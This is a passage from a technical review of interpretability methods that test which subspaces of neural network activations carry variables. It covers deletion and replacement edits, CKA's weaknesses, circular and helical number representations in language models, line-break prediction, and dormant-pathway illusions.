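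The approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues describe exist even when the modulus is prime, so a looser version of the coset account might also cover the addition networks. That version would have to drop the requirement that a neuron treat all members of a coset alike, which is the property Stander and colleagues measured.

An intervention would be more useful if the rival accounts predicted different results. In a network that fits the ρ-set account, one could change the five fixed numbers in only some neurons. Each altered neuron would still be constant on its cosets, and its inputs would still cancel for the same products, so the coset account gives no reason to expect harm. The ρ-set account predicts that the margin would start to vary between inputs and that the error would rise. Training had left some of the 100 networks on S₅ in roughly this state, and they had higher error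 than the others. But they also had larger weights, so this comparison is less conclusive than a deliberate change to one network would be.

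## Intervening on directions and subspaces

Researchers can also intervene on networks that are too large to reverse-engineer completely. They use PCA or a fitted curve to choose one or more directions in a layer, change the activity along those directions while the network runs, and observe the output. The conclusions they can draw depend on the kind of change.

### Deleting, keeping and replacing

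Let V be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular unit vectors, and let m be the layer's mean activation. The columns span a subspace, in which an input with activation x has coordinates z = (x − m)V. Let z′ be the coordinates of a different input.

| Operation | New activation | Question it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the subspace | x − zVᵀ | Does the network need it? |
| Keep only the subspace | m + zVᵀ | Is it enough? |
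| Replace the coordinates | x + (z′ − z)Vᵀ | Does it play a stated role? |

Necessity and sufficiency are separate properties. Suppose a network holds two values, *a* and *b*, each −1 or 1 with mean zero, and outputs their product. Deleting *a* sets it to zero, which makes the output zero, so *a* is necessary. Keeping only *a* sets *b* to zero, which also makes the output zero, so *a* is not sufficient. Now suppose another network holds *a* in each of two units and outputs the sign of their sum. The output is still correct if one unit is deleted or if only that unit is kept, so the unit is sufficient but not necessary.

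These conclusions hold only for the inputs and outputs tested. Deletion also tests only the weak prediction that performance will fall, which almost any damage to a network would cause. Replacement can test a much more specific prediction. If a model is asked for the day two days after Monday and we replace Monday's coordinates with Thursday's, the answer should change to Saturday. A damaged model that picked days of the week at random would give that answer only one time in seven. Even so, a successful replacement does not distinguish between mechanisms that would produce the same new answer, which was also the weakness of the coset interventions.

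### Deleting components by variance rank

The simplest way to choose a subspace is by variance. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, compared principal components with single neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on ImageNet. In its first fully connected layer, 42 components explain 80% of the variance, while the same share requires the 2,782 highest-variance neurons. They then deleted components or neurons one after another, starting with the highest variance, and measured accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, deleting components reduced accuracy more than deleting the same number of neurons.

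The result shows that AlexNet depends on activity in its leading components. It is weaker evidence that components are better units of explanation than neurons, because deleting 42 components removes far more variance than deleting 42 neurons. Suppose 100 neurons each carry the same signal with variance 1, plus independent noise with variance 0.01, and the output is their average. The first component accounts for 99% of the variance, so deleting it destroys the signal. Deleting one neuron removes 1% of the variance and hardly changes the output. The comparison therefore shows that the signal is spread over many neurons, which is one of Dey and colleagues' conclusions. Comparing the directions themselves would require deleting equal amounts of variance.

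Deleting a subspace also has the same effect whichever axes we use to describe it. If deleting the first ten components harms accuracy, deleting any other ten perpendicular directions that span the same subspace would harm it equally, so the test does not show that the individual components are variables in the computation. In a user study with 22 participants, images arranged along a component were easier to tell from a shuffled sequence than images arranged along a neuron. This shows that people can follow the components, but not whether the network computes with them.

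Keeping only the leading components preserves as much variance as possible, but not necessarily the output. For example, when Li's group tested language models on science questions, keeping only the 50 leading components gave accuracy close to chance. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proves that principal components are the best choice by its measure of preserved accuracy under assumptions it calls "extremely stringent", including that the later layers preserve distances.

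### Similarity scores that miss a deletion

Researchers often compare representations with a similarity score instead of testing the network. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, examined whether such scores detect deletions that matter. They deleted principal components from the 768-unit last layer of BERT base, starting with the smallest. At each stage they measured how accurately a linear probe classified the sentiment of film reviews. The probe was 80% accurate with all components present, compared with 50% for guessing.

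A deletion counted as detected if it changed the score by more than the typical difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

| Similarity score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | 97% | 63% |

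CKA compares the dot products between all pairs of inputs in two representations. It scores 1 if these agree up to scale. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) points out that it resembles canonical correlation with extra weights from the eigenvalues. When one representation is the other with some components deleted, the formula reduces to

CKA = √(Σ λᵢ² over the components kept / Σ λᵢ² over all components).

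CKA squares the eigenvalues, so the small ones have almost no effect on it. If the 768 eigenvalues fell as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, keeping only the 23 largest would discard 48% of the variance, but the CKA between the original and reduced representations would be 0.99.

The same formula makes CKA extremely sensitive to the largest component. *Geometric Stability* (2026) tested this on synthetic data whose singular values fell as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on (eigenvalues 1, 1/4, 1/9). Deleting the first component lowered CKA from 1 to 0.273, and deleting the first five lowered it to 0.043. CKA can therefore change a lot when behaviour stays the same, or barely change when behaviour does, depending on which components the network uses.

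Canonical correlation detected the deletions earliest, but it is too sensitive to the random seed. The seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds scored as less similar than the seventh layer and any other layer that Ding and colleagues compared it with inside one model. This sensitivity makes a measured difference hard to interpret.

In this experiment, Ding and colleagues measured the accuracy of a probe rather than of BERT itself, because they did not run the rest of the model on the reduced activations. Testing whether a model uses a subspace requires changing the activations while the model runs.

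### Circles of days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on the circular representations of weekdays and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The models had to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143.

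The researchers first projected the activations on the day or month word onto their five leading principal components. Within these they fitted a linear map P from the activations to points on a circle, with each day or month at its proper angle. To turn Monday into Thursday, they then built a new activation

x* = m + (the vector that P maps to Thursday's angle, relative to the mean).

This combines two of the operations by replacing the coordinates on the circle and setting everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the prompts. The new coordinates come from an ideal circle, so the edit takes only the label from an actual run with Thursday.

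Engels and colleagues measured success as the score of the original correct answer minus the score of the new one, averaged over several hundred edits for weekdays and over 1,500 for months. In early layers, editing only the circle had almost the same effect as copying the entire activation from a prompt with the other day or month. The effect disappeared at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the information to the last token. Two coordinates are thus enough to specify the day or month in the question for the later layers.

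Editing the circle usually worked better than replacing all five leading components, even though the circle lies inside them. This is probably because the five-component edit left the rest of the activation unchanged, including other information about the original day. In the circle edit, Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest because they expected such "backup" information to interfere. If this explanation is right, the models also use directions outside the five with the most variance, and the circle is sufficient but is not the only place where the day is represented.

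The effect of an edit also depends on which plane is used. The researchers had independently found a weekday circle by grouping the dictionary directions of a sparse autoencoder. At layer 8 of Mistral, edits in the plane of that circle gave an average score difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the plane fitted to the principal components, where more negative values mean a stronger shift to the new answer. When they applied both planes two layers earlier, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, but the principal-component plane gave 0.03, essentially no shift. Two planes can therefore pass the same test at one layer and still differ in how well they match what the model uses.

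GPT-2 also has circles of days and months, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, about as many as guessing would. This fits Karkada and colleagues' finding that word counts alone can produce such circles. The replacement test, rather than the presence of circles, distinguishes Mistral and Llama from GPT-2.

The edits do not show that Mistral or Llama calculates by moving around the circle. Replacing the month would change the answer in the same way if the model first converted the month to an ordinary number, as Feucht's group found in Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of the Llama model. The two results are compatible because the edits changed the input to the calculation, not its intermediate steps.

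Engels and colleagues also moved the activity at layer 5 of Mistral to points on a grid inside and outside the circle. The resulting map of answers suggested that the model determines the day from the angle. This supports the view that the circle is a two-dimensional variable, but a simple lookup would produce the same map. If each day had its own direction and the model output the day whose direction had the largest dot product with the activity, the answer would depend only on the angle, regardless of the distance from the centre.

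### Helices and addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, followed a calculation further, through to its result. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them correctly. They modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted combination of a itself and the waves

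cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so they call the version with several circles a generalised helix. One of its nine functions, the sine with period 2, is zero for every whole number.

To test it, they gave the model a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the helix fit for the right number. They measured how much this raised the score of the right answer, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. For comparison, they substituted the right number's actual activation, its first nine principal components, and a polynomial fit with nine terms. The table gives each method's best result across GPT-J's layers as a share of the actual activation's effect.

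| Task | Nine principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 74% | 86% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 83% | 95% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 96% | 83% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 85% | 66% | 62% |
| Whether a is odd or even | 102% | 113% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 71% | 68% | 44% |

The first nine principal components capture at least as much variance as any other nine directions, yet the helix did better on addition. Some of the directions the model uses for addition must therefore have less variance than some it uses less or not at all. On three other tasks the helix did worse than the components, so the activations contain further structure needed for these tasks. For rounded division, the helix did no better than a polynomial, which is understandable because that task depends mostly on a number's approximate size.

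Several controls support the result for addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no effect, so not just any nine functions would work. Fitting and testing on separate numbers made no meaningful difference. Deleting the helix directions damaged addition about as much as deleting the number's whole activation. The helix is therefore close to both sufficient and necessary for this task.

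The researchers then fitted a helix for the sum a + b to the activations at the last token, where the answer has to appear. At some layers, this helix restored more of the answer than 27 principal components. In GPT-J, they found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, move the helices for a and b to the last token. The feed-forward networks in layers 14–18 then produce the helix for a + b, and those in layers 19–27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. When the researchers replaced those neurons' inputs with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the actual values.

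Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers. Their evidence for the variables is good, but they acknowledge that they could not find where the model multiplies cosines and sines to get the helix for a + b. That step would distinguish the clock from rivals such as the pizza algorithm, which starts from the same circles. Finding a helix for a + b on the last token is not enough, because any method of adding whose result has the same format as other numbers would leave one there.

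The helix for a + b also had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect this is because its feed-forward networks are designed differently, and they acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods working together.

### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a full account of how a large model uses a curved representation. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute how many characters the line already contains, how many more it can hold, and whether the next word fits.

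They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activations after the second layer for each character count. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages, which lay along a twisting curve. A linear probe also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. The probe result alone might have suggested that the model stores the count along a straight line.

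Deleting the leading components of these averages at one early layer greatly increased the prediction error when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. The baseline, deleting a random subspace of the same size, is weak because a few random directions in a wide layer hold almost no variance. The small effect on other tokens is more convincing than the comparison with this baseline, because general damage would have affected those tokens too.

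Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace found by PCA may also hold unrelated features in superposition, so deleting it could damage those features too. They consider this less likely here because the count is active on nearly every token, which leaves other features little room to share its directions.

For the replacement test, they used a prompt whose last line contained 42 characters and whose next word was "aluminum". They subtracted the average activation for a count of 42 and added the average for another count. They also changed the count on the preceding token to keep the context consistent, and made the edit at three adjacent layers. Changing only the six coordinates in the subspace changed whether the model predicted a line break. This tests a more demanding prediction than the deletion test does, but on one prompt rather than many.

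Unlike the other two, the study also uses the weights to explain what later layers do with the curve. An attention head multiplies the vectors of two tokens by learned matrices, and the dot product of the results determines how strongly one token attends to the other. In certain heads, these matrices rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, at a small offset, with the curve for the line's width. The dot product is then largest when the count is just below the width, so the head responds as the end of the line approaches. This would be impossible if each quantity lay on a single line through the origin, because the dot product would grow with both numbers.

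The output of one such head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the combined outputs of several heads with different offsets can. Their sum follows a curve, and two components account for 92% of its variance. Deleting or replacing activity in those two components also changed the prediction of line breaks. Near its end, the model represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real text, such a boundary gave an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

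The researchers have not yet explained some steps, including how the model combines the lengths of earlier lines into one estimate of the width. It might use the longest line or an average that favours recent ones.

### Changing what brain activity controls

Neuroscientists rarely know the weights that connect one group of cells to another, but a brain–computer interface lets them choose the final readout. A computer records a group of neurons and converts their activity into cursor movement using a formula that the experimenter can change at any time.

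In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler and colleagues (2014) used a brain-computer interface to test whether the few dimensions seen in motor cortex reflect a real limit on its activity. They identified the low-dimensional subspace that monkeys' neural activity normally occupied, then changed the formula that converted this activity into cursor movements. Some new formulas read the same subspace but assigned its patterns to different movements, while others required patterns outside it. The monkeys learned the first type more readily.

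This result is better evidence for Humphries's strong principle, that the few dimensions reflect how the circuit operates, than any count of dimensions from passive recordings. If the low dimension were only a by-product of an easy task, the monkeys should have been able to produce patterns outside the subspace when the new formula rewarded those patterns. But the result concerns learning over a short period, and it does not show which connections cause the limit or what the circuit calculates within the subspace.

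In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, Oby and colleagues (2025) extended the test from patterns to their order in time. They challenged monkeys to produce the natural sequence of neural activity in reverse, and the monkeys could not. Two circuits could produce the same patterns in different orders and have the same covariance, so a spectrum would not reveal this constraint.

In both experiments, the researchers changed what the activity controlled and let the animal produce the activity itself. Because they didn't edit the activity, they avoided a problem that affects edits to artificial networks.

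### Dormant pathways

An edited activation may be one that the network would never produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that replacing coordinates can then change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. A small example in the spirit of theirs has an input x of −1 or 1 and three units:

- h₁ = x, which later layers ignore
- h₂ = 0 for every input, although later layers would respond to it
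- h₃ = x, which carries the signal

The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. In a run with x = −1, we can replace the coordinate along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ with its value from a run with x = 1. The units change from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1), and the output changes from −1 to 1, just as if the input had changed. The edit used the difference in h₁, which does not affect the output, to push h₂ to a value that it never takes in an unedited run.

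This direction passes all three tests. Deleting it turns the units into (x/2, −x/2, x), which makes the output zero, so the direction appears necessary. Keeping only this direction gives (x/2, x/2, 0) and an output of x, so it also appears sufficient. Yet the network computes its output entirely through h₃. Replacing h₁ or h₂ separately would expose the problem, because neither has any effect alone.

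*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) disputes the wider argument. It argues that the proposed definition of an illusion also covers explanations that researchers would regard as correct, and that the cases in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. These objections concern how common the problem is and what to call it, but the arithmetic of the example still holds. To look for the problem in a particular model, researchers can check whether the part of the subspace that drives the output varies on ordinary inputs.

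Choosing directions by PCA gives some protection. If a direction u is completely dormant, activity has no variance along it, so Cu = 0. For any principal component v with a positive eigenvalue λ,

uᵀv = uᵀCv / λ = 0,

which means that u is perpendicular to v. Replacing coordinates along such components cannot push the activity along u. The edits to circles and helices took place within the leading 5 and 100 components respectively, so they could not have used a pathway that was entirely dormant on the inputs that supplied the components. The guarantee does not extend to directions chosen by searching the whole layer for the largest effect on the output.

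### Unusual activations and backup components

Even an edit within the leading components can produce an unusual activation. Suppose seven weekdays lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, so their average is the centre. Replacing each day's coordinates with this average moves every day to a point at distance 1 from all seven original positions, while neighbouring days are only 0.87 apart. If the model then fails, the cause may be partly that later layers have never received such an activation, and not only that the edit removed information about the day. Using the coordinates of a randomly chosen day instead avoids the empty centre, but those coordinates may still conflict with the rest of the activation.

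In transformers, normalisation also enlarges whatever a deletion leaves behind. If the deleted component holds a fraction p of a vector's squared length, normalisation multiplies the rest by 1/√(1 − p). With p = 0.99, all the other features become ten times larger in the input to the next layer. A deletion can also change how the model distributes attention. For example, removing the massive activation from LLaMA3 8B made its attention sinks disappear.

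These side effects can make a subspace look more important than it is, and backup components can have the opposite effect. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found attention heads in GPT-2 that take over part of a task when researchers delete the heads that normally perform it. A small drop in performance after a deletion therefore does not show that the deleted part was unused.

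Replacement can reveal a duplicate that deletion misses. Suppose two units both hold x and the output is their average. Changing one unit from −1 to 1 moves the output from −1 to 0, halfway to the new answer. A partial effect like this is a reason to look for a second copy and replace both together, or to replace the rest of the activation with its average, as Engels and colleagues did. But the averaging method tests whether the chosen subspace is sufficient to produce the output, and the model may normally also use the directions that the edit removed.
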